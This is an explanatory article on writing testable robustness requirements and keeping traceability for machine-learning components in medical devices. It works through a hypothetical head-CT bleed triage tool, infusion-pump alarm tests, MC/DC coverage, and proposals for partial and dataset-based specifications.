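# Robustness requirements and traceability for machine learning in medical devices

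## Medical software, learned models and what a robustness requirement is

A robustness requirement for a medical device specifies in writing, before testing, which variations in its inputs or setting a machine-learning component must tolerate and how much performance it may lose under them. Manufacturers need such requirements because scanners, patients and working habits differ between hospitals. Traceability means keeping records that link each requirement back to the harm it guards against and forward to the data, software and test results that support the claim that the device meets it. Both ideas come from conventional engineering, in which a team writes down what a program must do and then checks that the program does it. This is harder with machine learning, because a model's behaviour comes from data and nobody can write down its correct output for every input.

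### What counts as medical device software

Only some hospital software counts as a medical device, depending on the purpose its maker intends. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) is a group of national regulators that works towards common concepts. Its *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) uses "medical device software" for any software that meets the definition of a medical device, whether it runs inside hardware, such as an infusion pump, or on its own on a phone or a server. Simmons & Simmons' *Software under the medical devices regulations* explains that European guidance from 2019 similarly covered software with a medical purpose, whether it stands alone or drives another device.

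The US Congress has excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists software for hospital administration, healthy living unrelated to any disease, keeping patient records, and storing or displaying certain data. Some software that advises clinicians is also excluded if it meets certain conditions, including that the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice.

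Intended use affects how strict the requirements are, as well as whether the rules apply. IMDRF treats two otherwise identical products with different intended contexts of use as distinct devices. A program that moves a suspicious scan up a radiologist's reading list and a program that sends patients home without a reading could share the same code, but an error in the second would do far more harm, so its requirements would have to be stricter.

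### How developers train and test a learned model

A learned model is a program component whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data, not from rules written by a programmer. Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues (2022) write in *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* that device regulation generally treats a learned model as software with large parts generated from data by other software, the training procedure. The training data, the training procedure and the finished model all affect what the device does, so all three come under scrutiny.

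Take a model that has to recognise bleeding on head scans. Developers collect scans, and specialists label each one "bleeding" or "no bleeding". The model itself is a long formula with adjustable numbers, often millions of them, which turns the brightness values of a scan into a score between 0 and 1. Before training the scores are worthless. The training program runs labelled scans through the formula and measures the error with a loss function. A common choice is −ln *p*, where *p* is the score given to the correct answer. If a scan does show bleeding, a score of 0.9 costs about 0.11 and a score of 0.3 costs about 1.20. For *n* scans *x*ᵢ with labels *y*ᵢ, training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small:

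(1/*n*) Σᵢ loss(*f*_θ(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

The program calculates which way to move each parameter to lower this average, moves them all by a small step, and repeats this many thousands of times, without anyone writing a rule for what blood looks like.

Developers normally divide their data into three parts. They use training data to set the model's parameters and tuning data to choose between versions and settings, such as the score above which the device raises a flag. They hold back the test data until the model is final. IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (April 2026) advises manufacturers to plan from the start for enough data to keep the training and test sets independent. Independence matters because a model with millions of parameters can reproduce the labels of its training scans almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones.

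Testing a model on separate data does not show how it will perform elsewhere if those data come from the same place as the training data. Petersen and colleagues cite a system for finding pneumonia on chest X-rays that performed poorly when moved from one recording site to others. Another system diagnosed hip fractures mainly from patient traits and hospital process variables, almost regardless of the X-ray. A third, built to recognise melanoma, was influenced by ink that surgeons had drawn on the skin. Each model had learned something that correlated with the right answer in its data but might not do so elsewhere.

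### Where models sit in devices

Most of the learned models that American regulators have allowed onto the market analyze images or other recordings of the body. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publicly listed 1,614 AI-enabled devices by September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. None used generative AI. The Congressional Research Service reports that most are in radiology, cardiology and neurology. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes a study published in July 2026, which also found that growth had concentrated in image-rich specialties.

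A model is rarely the whole device, and IMDRF distinguishes the two with a pair of examples. In software that helps a radiologist look for cancer, the user may directly see the model's output, which is whether and where an image shows signs of disease. Evaluators can then assess fairly directly whether that output is accurate and useful. In an automated insulin system, a model estimates present and future blood glucose from sensor readings and from what the user has eaten or plans to do, and a separate function may turn the estimate into a dose. The model's accuracy is only part of what determines how well this system works, and evaluators may instead assess whether the whole device improves the patient's condition.

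The two examples also differ in how involved a person is before the software's output affects care. IMDRF distinguishes four degrees of autonomy. At the lowest, a user considers the output before deciding what to do. Under supervision, the output takes effect without approval, but a user can intervene. A conditionally autonomous device acts alone in some cases and requests review in others, as when software filters out normal findings and passes abnormal ones to a clinician. A fully autonomous device affects care with no user involved. Requirements matter more when a person has less chance to catch an error.

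### The vocabulary of requirements

FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) defines a *requirement* broadly, as "any need or expectation for a system or for its software". For example, a digital thermometer might be required to show the word "fever" whenever body temperature is 38.0 °C or higher. A *specification* is the set of requirements that together define correct behaviour. The thermometer's specification could include the fever rule and rules for a low battery and for a probe that has lost contact with the skin. FDA adds that a specification usually indicates how to check conformity, which makes it useful to a tester.

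*Verification* means checking that the software meets its stated requirements. For a thermometer, an engineer might feed in 37.9, 38.0 and 38.1 °C and look at the display. *Validation* means checking that the device meets users' needs in its intended use. Parents might try the thermometer on a restless child at night while observers note whether they read it correctly. A thermometer can pass verification but fail validation, for instance if nobody can read the display in the dark.

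Machine-learning developers and medical device engineers can mean different things by "validation". Developers often call their tuning data the "validation set", so a device engineer who hears that a model "has passed validation" may think this is a finding about patients when it refers to a step in development. IMDRF recommends avoiding the word for training and tuning.

An *acceptance criterion* is the threshold, fixed in advance, that a test result must reach. For example, in a water bath held at 38.00 °C, the thermometer must read between 37.9 and 38.1 °C. IMDRF places the choice of metrics and thresholds in the planning stage, partly because it affects which data the team has to collect. Setting the threshold early also matters because a team that has already seen the results can always pick one that it passes.

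*Traceability* means recorded links, readable in both directions, between hazards, requirements, data, software, tests and results. In the thermometer's file, the hazard "a feverish child goes untreated" is linked to the fever requirement, then to the code that implements it, the three-temperature test and the test's result. A reader can follow the links forwards to check whether every hazard has a test, or backwards from a failed test to find which hazard is no longer controlled.

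### An example device

The example here is a hypothetical program that flags suspected bleeding on head CT scans so that a radiologist reads them sooner. It is not based on a real product, and all its numbers are illustrative.

IMDRF suggests that a statement of intended use cover the medical purpose, the condition, the patients, the users, the setting, any contraindications, and the inputs and outputs with their place in the workflow. For the example device it could read as follows:

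> The device is software that triages head CT scans for suspected bleeding inside the skull. Radiologists use it for adult scans taken without contrast dye in a hospital emergency department. It is not for scans taken after brain surgery. When the software flags a scan, the scan moves to the top of the reading list. A radiologist reads every scan, flagged or not.

Inside the device, a learned model gives each scan a score between 0 and 1, and a few lines of ordinary code flag the scan if its score reaches a set threshold. The device comes closest to IMDRF's supervised category because the list changes order without anyone's approval but the radiologist can override it.

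Suppose an emergency department takes 1,000 such scans, 100 of which show bleeding. The model flags 95 of the 100, so its sensitivity is 95%. It also wrongly flags 90 of the 900 scans without bleeding, so its specificity, the share of scans without bleeding that it does not flag, is 90%. The five scans with bleeding that it misses are still read, but in their ordinary turn, and the wait can harm a patient with a bleed in the head.

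### From a wish to a requirement

A tester cannot verify the requirement "The model shall be robust" because "robust" has several meanings. In *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 studies and found eight distinct concepts of robustness, including robustness to noisy inputs and to deliberate attacks. Two people could read the requirement with different concepts in mind and both believe that the model satisfies it. IMDRF's draft describes robustness as the ability to keep performing outside ideal conditions, but does not specify those conditions.

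Here is a version for the example device that someone could test:

> On head CT scans with noise added to simulate a 30% lower X-ray dose, the model's sensitivity shall be no more than 3 percentage points below its sensitivity on the same scans without the added noise. The manufacturer shall show this with 95% confidence.

The requirement specifies a *variation*, which is noise of a stated kind and amount. Noise in CT grows roughly with the inverse square root of the dose, so a 30% lower dose means about 20% more noise (1/√0.7 ≈ 1.20), which a tester can simulate on a computer. The *metric* is sensitivity. The *tolerance* is 3 percentage points, which means that per 1,000 scans, up to three more patients with a bleed would wait in the ordinary queue. Whether that is acceptable has to be decided by judging the harm, because no property of the model can settle it.

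The requirement includes a *level of confidence* because any test uses a limited number of scans. Let *U* be the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the true loss of sensitivity, calculated from the test. The acceptance criterion is *U* ≤ 3 points. With an observed loss of 2 points, the model passes if *U* is 2.8 and fails if *U* is 3.8, as it might well be in a small test. A model whose true loss exceeds 3 points has at most about a one-in-twenty chance of passing.

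The requirement is not enough on its own. A model that flagged every scan would meet it, because its sensitivity would be 100% with or without noise, but the model would be useless for triage. The specification therefore also needs a requirement that limits false flags under the same noise.

### Two meanings of "certified"

People in this field use "certified" in two unrelated senses. In the regulatory sense, a certified device has official permission to be on the market. European manufacturers speak of CE certification. In the United States, the term depends on the route to market. Most AI-enabled devices there have been "cleared", which, as the Congressional Research Service explains, requires a finding that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The highest-risk class generally needs "premarket approval". "Regulatory approval" is a convenient name for all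 these permissions.

Certified robustness, in the mathematical sense, is a guarantee that a model's output stays within bounds for a defined set of inputs. For the example device, a certificate might state that if every brightness value in a given scan shifts by at most a small amount ε, in any pattern, the score stays above the threshold and the flag remains. The guarantee covers every scan in the set, including those nobody has tested. It covers a tilted head or a different scanner only if the set includes them, and it does not establish that the original flag was correct. This kind of certification is separate from regulatory approval, and a device can have either without the other.

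### The chain from harm to change

For the example device, the evidence behind the noise requirement forms a chain, and each link depends on those before it.

| Link | In the example device |
|---|---|
| Harm | A patient with a bleed waits too long because noise in the scan kept the score below the threshold |
| Requirement | Sensitivity falls by no more than 3 points under the stated noise |
| Data | Labelled scans from several hospitals, with separate sets for training, tuning and testing |
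| Model | One numbered version, with fixed parameters and a fixed threshold |
| Test | The same bleeding scans with and without added noise, judged by *U* ≤ 3 points |
| Approval | A regulator reviews the evidence and permits sale for the stated intended use |
| Change | The manufacturer retrains the model, or a hospital buys a new scanner, and someone must decide which links still hold |

The traceability chain should include software changes because they often introduce defects, and did so long before machine learning. When FDA analysed 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998, it attributed 242 to software failures. In 192 of those, a change made after the software's first production and distribution had introduced the defect.

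## How conventional medical software is tested against its requirements

Manufacturers were linking harms to requirements and tests long before they put machine learning models into devices. They usually follow IEC 62304, a standard that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published as *Medical device software* (2006). It sets out the tasks a manufacturer must carry out and the records it must keep, from planning through to maintenance after release. It does not cover validation or final release of the device, so following it does not show that a device meets its users' needs. An amendment, IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), added rules for older software and changed how manufacturers classify software by risk, while work on a second edition continued.

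### Safety classes

The work the standard requires depends on the software's safety class. To assign a class, the manufacturer considers the worst hazardous situation the software could contribute to and judges whether the risk is acceptable given the safeguards outside the software. Software is in class A if it cannot contribute to a hazardous situation or if the risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, the software is in class B when the possible harm is a non-serious injury and in class C when it is death or serious injury. Class C rules apply until the manufacturer has assigned a class.

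External safeguards can be hardware, independent software or clinical procedures. According to the test-tool vendor LDRA, only hardware could lower the class before the amendment. In the head-CT example, the radiologist who reads every scan is an external safeguard, but a weak one against delay because the reading may come too late.

| Task | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write testable requirements and trace them to their source | Yes | Yes | Yes |
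| Document the architecture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Document a detailed design for each unit | No | No | Yes |
| Verify units and test their integration | No | Yes | Yes |
| Test the whole software against every requirement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trace each hazardous situation to a verified risk control | No | Yes | Yes |

### From requirement to trace link

An infusion pump pushes a drug through a tube into a patient's vein. If the tube kinks, the patient stops receiving the drug and the pressure in the tube rises. Suppose that this could kill a patient and that the software is in class C. One of its requirements, with invented values, could be:

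> During an infusion, when the pressure sensor reports a value from 80 to 200 kPa, the software shall stop the motor, sound the alarm and show "Line blocked" within 2 seconds.

Under IEC 62304, each software requirement must be unambiguous, testable and uniquely identifiable, must not contradict other requirements, and must be traceable to a system requirement or another source. Neither "The pump shall warn promptly of high pressure" nor "The model shall be robust" would be testable. For class B and C software, the requirements must also include any risk controls implemented in software, such as a high-pressure alarm.

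The architecture then divides the program into parts, which for the pump might be a pressure monitor, a motor controller and a display. In class C, the manufacturer must also identify any parts it has to keep separate to control a risk, for example by running them on different processors. Designers divide the parts further until they reach units, the smallest pieces the manufacturer chooses to treat separately.

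Testing goes in the opposite direction, from small pieces to the whole. A unit test might check only the function that compares a reading with 80. Class C adds acceptance criteria for units where they are relevant, including fault handling and behaviour at boundaries. An integration test checks that the pressure monitor makes the motor controller stop the motor. The standard suggests also testing abnormal conditions and foreseeable misuse at this stage. System testing covers every software requirement. Each test needs an input, an expected outcome, a pass/fail criterion and a procedure. The tester records the software version, the equipment and tools, the date and the result so someone else can repeat the test.

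The standard requires the development plan to cover traceability between system requirements, software requirements, system tests and risk controls in the software, and it requires testers to record which test verifies which requirement. Another clause requires a link from the hazardous situation to the part of the software involved, then to the specific software cause, the risk control and the verification of that control. *Medical Device Software Traceability*, by Mc Caffery, Casey and colleagues, quotes this clause in full. For the pump, the hazardous situation is a blocked tube that nobody notices. The part involved is the pressure monitor, and one possible cause is that it keeps using an old reading after the sensor's cable has come loose. The risk control is an alarm for a faulty sensor, and the verification is a test in which an engineer unplugs the sensor.

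### Choosing test values for the pump alarm

Suppose the sensor sends ten readings a second, each a whole number stored in 16 bits. Each reading can take 65,536 values, which a computer could try one by one. But the software may also react to the order of readings, and a single second of operation allows more than 10⁴⁸ different sequences, so testers have to choose which ones to try.

Testers begin by dividing the inputs into *equivalence classes*, groups of inputs that the software should treat alike. Readings from 0 to 79 kPa should leave the pump running and readings from 80 to 200 kPa should trigger the alarm, so a tester might pick 40 and 140 to represent the two classes. These values would not reveal the common mistake of writing "greater than 80" instead of "80 or greater", which only a reading of exactly 80 exposes. Testers therefore add *boundary values*, the values at the edges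 of each class, here 0, 79, 80 and 200.

Abnormal inputs are harder because the requirement does not cover them. A sensor with a range of 0 to 200 kPa should never report −1 or 201, but a broken one might, or it might stop sending readings altogether. If the last reading was 40 kPa and the software keeps it in memory, the pump will go on running against a blocked tube without an alarm. The tester cannot write down an expected outcome for any of these cases until the team adds another requirement:

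> During an infusion, when the sensor reports a value below 0 or above 200 kPa, or sends no value for 1 second, the software shall stop the motor, sound the alarm and show "Sensor fault" within 2 seconds.

The two requirements together give these test cases:

| Input during an infusion | Reason for choosing it | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|
| −1 kPa | Just below the sensor's range | Stop, alarm, "Sensor fault" |
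| 0 kPa | Lowest valid reading | Keep infusing, no alarm |
| 40 kPa | Middle of the normal class | Keep infusing, no alarm |
| 79 kPa | Just below the alarm limit | Keep infusing, no alarm |
| 80 kPa | At the alarm limit | Stop, alarm, "Line blocked" |
| 140 kPa | Middle of the alarm class | Stop, alarm, "Line blocked" |
| 200 kPa | Highest valid reading | Stop, alarm, "Line blocked" |
| 201 kPa | Just above the sensor's range | Stop, alarm, "Sensor fault" |
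| 40 kPa, then a gap of 0.9 seconds before the next 40 kPa | Just short of the time limit | Keep infusing, no alarm |
| 40 kPa, then no further readings | Loss of the sensor | Stop, alarm, "Sensor fault" |

The tester also times the response. An alarm that sounds 2.1 seconds after a reading of 80 kPa fails the test.

### The stricter model from aviation

Aircraft software has to meet a more demanding standard, DO-178C. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) describes its place in the approval of large aeroplanes. Engineers judge how severe the loss of each function would be, then assign an assurance level from E, the lowest, to A, for failures that could be catastrophic. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen et al., 2001) explains the testing scheme of the previous edition, DO-178B. DO-178C kept the main elements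 of that scheme.

The scheme calls for both normal-range and robustness test cases. In the pump example, readings from 0 to 200 kPa are normal-range cases, while readings of −1 and 201 kPa and the lost sensor are robustness cases. "Robustness" here mostly concerns inputs that should not occur, whereas a slightly noisy CT scan is an ordinary input.

Aviation engineers call a requirement like the one about sensor faults a *derived requirement*, because it comes from a design decision and not directly from a higher-level requirement. The people who asked for a blocked-line alarm did not mention a stored reading. The software has to deal with one because the designers decided that it would keep the latest value. Hayhurst and colleagues point out that if the team fails to document a derived requirement, there will probably be no test for it, and checking that every requirement has a test will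 not reveal the gap.

*Structural coverage* is a way to find such gaps. The team runs its requirements-based tests while a tool records which parts of the code they exercise. Code that no test has reached may point to a missing test or a missing requirement, or it may be code that should not be there. The team then has to find out which and correct it. DO-178B sets three degrees of coverage:

- *Statement coverage*, for levels A to C, means that the tests run every statement at least once.
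- *Decision coverage*, for levels A and B, means that every decision in the code comes out both true and false.
- *Modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), for level A only, means in addition that each condition within a decision has changed the outcome on its own.

The difference matters when a decision has more than one condition. Suppose the pump's code stops the motor if the latest reading is 80 or greater (*A*) or the sensor has a fault (*B*).

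| Test | *A* | *B* | *A* or *B* | Motor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reading of 140 kPa, sensor working | True | False | True | Stops |
| 2. Reading of 40 kPa, then no further readings | False | True | True | Stops |
| 3. Reading of 40 kPa, sensor working | False | False | False | Runs |

Test 1 runs the instruction that stops the motor, so it is enough by itself for statement coverage of this fragment. Tests 1 and 3 give decision coverage, but both would still pass if the programmer had forgotten *B*. MC/DC requires all three tests. Tests 1 and 3 differ only in *A* and have different outcomes, which shows that *A* can change the outcome on its own. Tests 2 and 3 show the same for *B*. For a decision with *n* conditions, MC/DC generally requires at least *n* + 1 tests, while testing every combination requires 2ⁿ. With ten conditions, the minimum for MC/DC is 11 tests, and testing every combination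 takes 1,024.

MC/DC can miss an error. If the programmer had written an "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of the conditions is true, all three tests would still pass. At 201 kPa both conditions are true, so the faulty code would leave the motor running. The boundary test at 201 kPa, which came from the requirement rather than the structure of the code, catches this.

Some engineers have objected that MC/DC is expensive and finds few errors that matter. Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, examined this objection using about 6,000 lines of software that controlled a satellite's orientation. They first tested the software against its specification, then measured coverage and added tests to reach MC/DC. Much of the code that the first round didn't cover was for handling errors, such as a failed sensor. Some of it implemented features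 missing from the specification, including a check for implausible voltage readings. Some could never run, and the team removed it.

The extra work also exposed a serious mistake. An early version of the code used the number 1 to record that the satellite's solar paddles were deployed. A later version used four bits, one per paddle, but parts of the program still compared the value with 1. As a result, the software used the wrong figures for the satellite's inertia when all four paddles were out. The effect was too small to notice in the first round of tests.

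Measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40% of all testing time. The study seems to support measuring coverage more strongly than it supports choosing MC/DC, the strictest measure, over weaker ones. Decision coverage would also have revealed the paddle error, and the problem that only MC/DC revealed would have done no damage. The study also covered a single program, in which only 11% of decisions had more than one condition.

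### What the standard involved at one hospital

Mc Caffery and colleagues found little published guidance on how to put traceability into practice. One detailed account comes from a German radiotherapy centre that uses proton and carbon ion beams. *First experiences with the implementation of the European standard EN 62304* (Höss, Lampe and colleagues, 2014) describes how a small team applied the European version of IEC 62304 to a program of about 8,400 lines. After engineers adjust the beam, the program compares the old and new settings of 177 control units and suggests which checks staff should make before treatment resumes. Checking everything takes about 48 hours, and the program reduces this to a few hours at most. The worst error would be to report that no check is needed when the beam is out of tolerance. The team put the program in class B, based on a risk analysis of the whole facility.

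Before the first release, the team spent about 87 person-hours assessing risks and 240 person-days putting 38 risk controls in place, which included much rewriting and testing. Part of the delay came from starting with a finished prototype. When its developers had to write down the requirements, they described something different from what they had built and proposed many changes. A team that wrote its requirements first might have needed less time.

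For traceability, Höss and colleagues gave each risk control a numbered ticket in an issue-tracking system. Programmers quoted the number when they submitted the matching code, which tied the requirement to its implementation. Each ticket passed through four people, any of whom could reject it. The team needed several attempts to find a way to keep its 11 requirements documents up to date without excessive work. Automation helped most with testing. Preparing and running 42 test cases by hand had taken five days, whereas 63 automated cases later took six hours.

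Within months of release, routine use revealed a hazard that the risk analysis had missed. Users could compare settings from a control unit's permanent memory with settings from its working memory, when the program should have compared two successive versions of the permanent settings. The team changed the program to refuse such comparisons unless the user specifically asks for one, in which case the printed result carries a warning. The trace links did not help find this hazard because they only connect hazards that someone has already listed.

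### What the method takes for granted

Requirements-based testing needs a known correct output for every test, because without one a tester can run the software but cannot decide whether it has passed. The pump's requirements supply that output for each row of the table, and the team could write another requirement to define any output that was missing.

The method also relies on tracing code to requirements. An engineer can point to the line that compares the reading with 80, explain why it is there and correct it if it is wrong. A learned model has no such line for each decision, and Delseny and colleagues note that standards such as DO-178C do not address data collection or model training. Structural coverage is much less informative for a neural network, a common kind of learned model, because one input can run nearly every line of its code. Researchers have proposed separate coverage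 measures for these networks.

Finally, testers assume that the software behaves similarly throughout an equivalence class. This is reasonable for the pump, because readings of 40 and 41 kPa go through the same few instructions, which anyone can check by reading the code. The assumption can fail even in ordinary code. In the satellite software, one variable counted the time spent in the current operating mode and was never supposed to be negative. Another part of the program converted it to a type of number that could be negative, so a large enough value would have changed sign. Dupuy and Leveson found that negative values could make the satellite change mode too early. A tester who treated all long times as one class and tried only one moderate value would have missed the error.

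## Why a learned model cannot be fully specified in advance

Requirements-based testing assumes that the correct outputs are known, that engineers can trace and fix the code, and that similar inputs produce similar behaviour. All three assumptions can fail for a learned model, and the last two fail even when the task has an exact mathematical answer.

### A programmed and a learned sine function

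Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, compare two imaginary developers who each have to compute the sine of a number. One of them writes a program from a standard formula:

sin *x* ≈ *x* − *x*³/3! + *x*⁵/5! − *x*⁷/7! + *x*⁹/9!

When *x* is 6, the program returns 7.029. That must be wrong, because a sine always lies between −1 and 1 (the true value is about −0.28). The programmer checks the terms and finds that the last one adds almost 28, because high powers of *x* grow too fast. Since the sine repeats every 2π, the programmer adds a line that shifts large inputs into the range from −π to π. The formula's error is never more than |*x*|¹¹/11!, which is at most about 0.007 in that range. Apart from rounding, this limit holds for every input, including those the programmer never tested.

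The other developer collects pairs of *x* and sin *x*, with *x* between −4π and 4π, and trains a small neural network on them. The network also sometimes returns values above 1, but its parameters do not correspond to terms in a formula, so the developer cannot tell which one to change by inspecting them. The developer can train ten networks and treat their disagreement as a warning sign. Disagreement did tend to be larger where the error was larger, but no theory gives a threshold for acceptable disagreement, and networks that agree can still be wrong. Outside the range of the training data, the developer has no grounds for trusting the network.

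Tambon and colleagues concede that they exaggerate the contrast by assuming that the second developer does not know the sine repeats. They also point out that this developer could reject inputs outside the training range. That is easy when the input is one number, but a CT slice typically has 512 × 512 points with 4,096 possible brightness values each, so the number of possible slices has about 947,000 digits. An upper and a lower limit cannot separate the slices that resemble the training data from the rest. Training scans lie far apart in a space this large, and a network can behave unpredictably between them. Equivalence classes are not justified here, because nobody can tell from a network's parameters whether it will treat two nearly identical scans alike.

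### When experts disagree on the correct answer

Some medical images have no agreed right answer that a tester could look up, as they could in the sine example. In *Is This Contrast?* (Lun, Walker and colleagues, 2020), 18 physicians examined 30 head CT scans for blood. Each patient had had a clot removed from a brain artery about a day earlier, and dye left over from that procedure can look like blood. All 18 physicians agreed on only five of the scans. Their overall agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.404, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

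The physicians seem to have applied different standards, each fairly consistently. When they read the same scans again a month later, they typically changed their minds about blood on only two of the 30, so carelessness does not explain much of the disagreement. Lun and colleagues did not calculate anyone's accuracy, because the disagreement would have made the figure meaningless. They had chosen a mix with many difficult scans, so agreement on ordinary emergency scans is probably much better. But the example device could still be given such a difficult scan. Its intended use covers "scans taken without contrast dye", and it is unclear whether that includes a scan taken without new dye that still shows dye from the day before.

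Testers therefore have to construct a reference answer, and their method affects the result. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* describes a study in which Savage and colleagues tested a device for detecting bleeding on 9,954 head CT scans. Where the device and the radiologist's report agreed, the researchers took their shared answer as correct. Specialists reviewed only the 447 scans on which the two differed, so a bleed that both had missed would have counted as a correct negative.

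Uncertain labels also make scores hard to interpret. If experts split evenly over a scan and the test set takes its label from one of them at random, another expert will match that label half the time, as would a coin toss. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues more generally that an expert may score no better than a random labeller when the reference answers are very uncertain. Some of a model's apparent errors may come from the images themselves. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026), dermatologists were less accurate, and agreed less with each other, on skin images that AI models had misclassified.

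*How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) proposes measuring a model against the range of expert opinions instead of a single reference. This is a fairer test, but it does not protect against a mistake that the experts share.

### Three separate difficulties

Some tasks have no complete definition. Delseny and colleagues give the example of a car that must detect pedestrians. A dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" leads to "human", and each new word needs its own definition. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, call this the grounding problem. A rule may say that a pedestrian has a head, two arms and two legs, but then someone has to define a leg in terms of pixels. Bleeding in the brain is also hard to define on CT, because fresh blood looks bright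 but so do calcium deposits and contrast dye, and older blood can be as dark as the brain around it.

Training data also define the task only by example. Engineers sometimes write the relation between a program and its purpose as *D*, *S* ⊨ *R*, meaning that the specification *S* guarantees the requirement *R* if the assumptions *D* about the surroundings are true. For the pump, *D* includes the assumption that pressure rises when the tube kinks, which an engineer can write down and check. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) explains that learned behaviour depends on assumptions implicit in the training data. A model trained at three hospitals may depend on how those hospitals set up their scanners, without anyone having written this down.

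The trained model can also have behaviour that nobody specified, such as the melanoma system's response to surgeons' ink. A model can learn such a shortcut even if every label is correct. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found, with examples that included medical imaging, that the same training procedure can produce many models with equally good test scores that behave very differently in use. Even if trace links to code were not lost, structural coverage would not expose a shortcut, because the shortcut is not a separate piece of code.

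These difficulties need different remedies. A panel of experts can settle what counts as a bleed, and data from more hospitals can make the examples more varied. Neither rules out shortcuts, although more varied data make some of them less useful. The sine network shows that limited examples and shortcuts can be problems even when the target is well defined, as the sine is.

A manufacturer still has to write requirements, even though a learned model cannot be fully specified in advance. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that developers have widely abandoned requirements engineering because they assume that machine learning is an entirely new kind of software. But much of any device is ordinary code. In *Requirements Specification of a Machine Learning-based Medical Software System*, Breda and Nakagawa specified a system that predicts respiratory conditions from voice recordings. They grouped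 its 26 use cases under access, sign-out, data collection and data submission. All of these can be specified in the usual way, but they do not define what makes a prediction correct.

### Treating the dataset as the detailed requirement

If nobody can write down the rule a model should follow, perhaps examples can take its place. Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022), in *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, suggest that the data could count as detailed requirements for a model's behaviour. A scan labelled "bleeding", for example, would require the model to answer "bleeding" for that scan. Delseny and colleagues also regard the dataset as part of the specification, so they expect it to be correct, complete and consistent, like any other specification. According to *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), developers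 of language-model systems increasingly write requirements in a similar way, as a set of reference cases, a scoring guide and thresholds, which they keep under version control and run throughout the system's life.

Salay and Czarnecki reject the training set as a substitute for a specification. A written requirement such as "Stop the motor at 80 kPa or above" applies to readings that nobody has tried, while 100,000 labelled scans give the correct output only for those scans. The training set may also contain few of the rare cases that matter most for safety, and a good match with its labels verifies very little. Mattioli and colleagues even say that the model's own parameters could count as detailed requirements. That seems to make the term meaningless, because every model complies with its own parameters.

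A better version of the idea sets requirements for the whole dataset. Mattioli and colleagues propose deriving a list of attributes from the operating domain, the conditions in which the device is meant to work. For head CT, the attributes might include the scanner model, the patient's age and the size and position of the bleed. A reviewer can then look for missing combinations of these attributes before training starts. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) applies the same approach to data labelling.

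This makes gaps easier to see but cannot close all of them. Ten attributes with four possible values each give just over a million combinations (4¹⁰), and Mattioli and colleagues accept that a test set might need millions of samples in the worst case. Delseny and colleagues add that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. For images, they think it is possible to detect some unrepresentative datasets but not to guarantee that a dataset is representative.

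### Combining a partial specification with a dataset specification

Salay and Czarnecki's own proposal adapts ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars. For each safety requirement on a learned component, the team writes the strongest partial specification it can, together with a specification of the data for training, tuning and testing. A complete specification allows exactly one output for each permitted input. A partial specification allows at least one and may leave several open. It can take the form of a condition on the input and a condition on the result:

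For every input *I*, if *I* satisfies the precondition, then *I* and the model's output *F*(*I*) together satisfy the postcondition.

It can also contain *invariants*, which are changes *g* to the input that must not affect the output, so that *F*(*g*(*I*)) = *F*(*I*). For the example device, a partial specification might include these statements:

| Statement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The score for every complete scan lies between 0 and 1 | Which score is right |
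| If slices are missing, the device shows "Cannot assess" | How to treat complete scans |
| Mirroring a scan from left to right does not change whether the device flags it | Whether the flag was right |
| Enlarging a bleed never removes the flag | How large a bleed must be to get a flag |

The team can implement the statement about missing slices without machine learning. Salay and Czarnecki recommend programming any safety requirement that can be specified completely and using a learned model only for the rest. The mirror statement applies to the model, and a tester can check it on unlabelled scans. For the learned part, the dataset specification has to ensure that the examples cover the range of inputs, with more examples where an error would do more harm. For head CT, that might mean extra scans with small bleeds near the brainstem.

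Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much a specification helps by assessing the methods that ISO 26262 recommends, weighted by how strongly it recommends each one. Without a specification, only about half of the testing methods and about half of the software review and analysis methods are usable. With a specification but a model that people cannot interpret, 97% of the testing methods are usable but only 26% of the review and analysis methods. These figures assume a complete specification, so a partial one would presumably make fewer methods usable.

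The main weakness is that the statements a team can write exactly tend to be less important. A model that flagged every complete scan would satisfy the whole table. A more useful statement, such as "flag every bleed larger than 5 millilitres", brings back the grounding problem, because someone still has to decide whether a bright patch is blood. Salay and Czarnecki can answer that the partial specification is meant to work together with labelled data. The labelled data test whether the flags are right, and the specification extends some properties to scans without labels. The team can also build these properties into training, or have the device check them during use.

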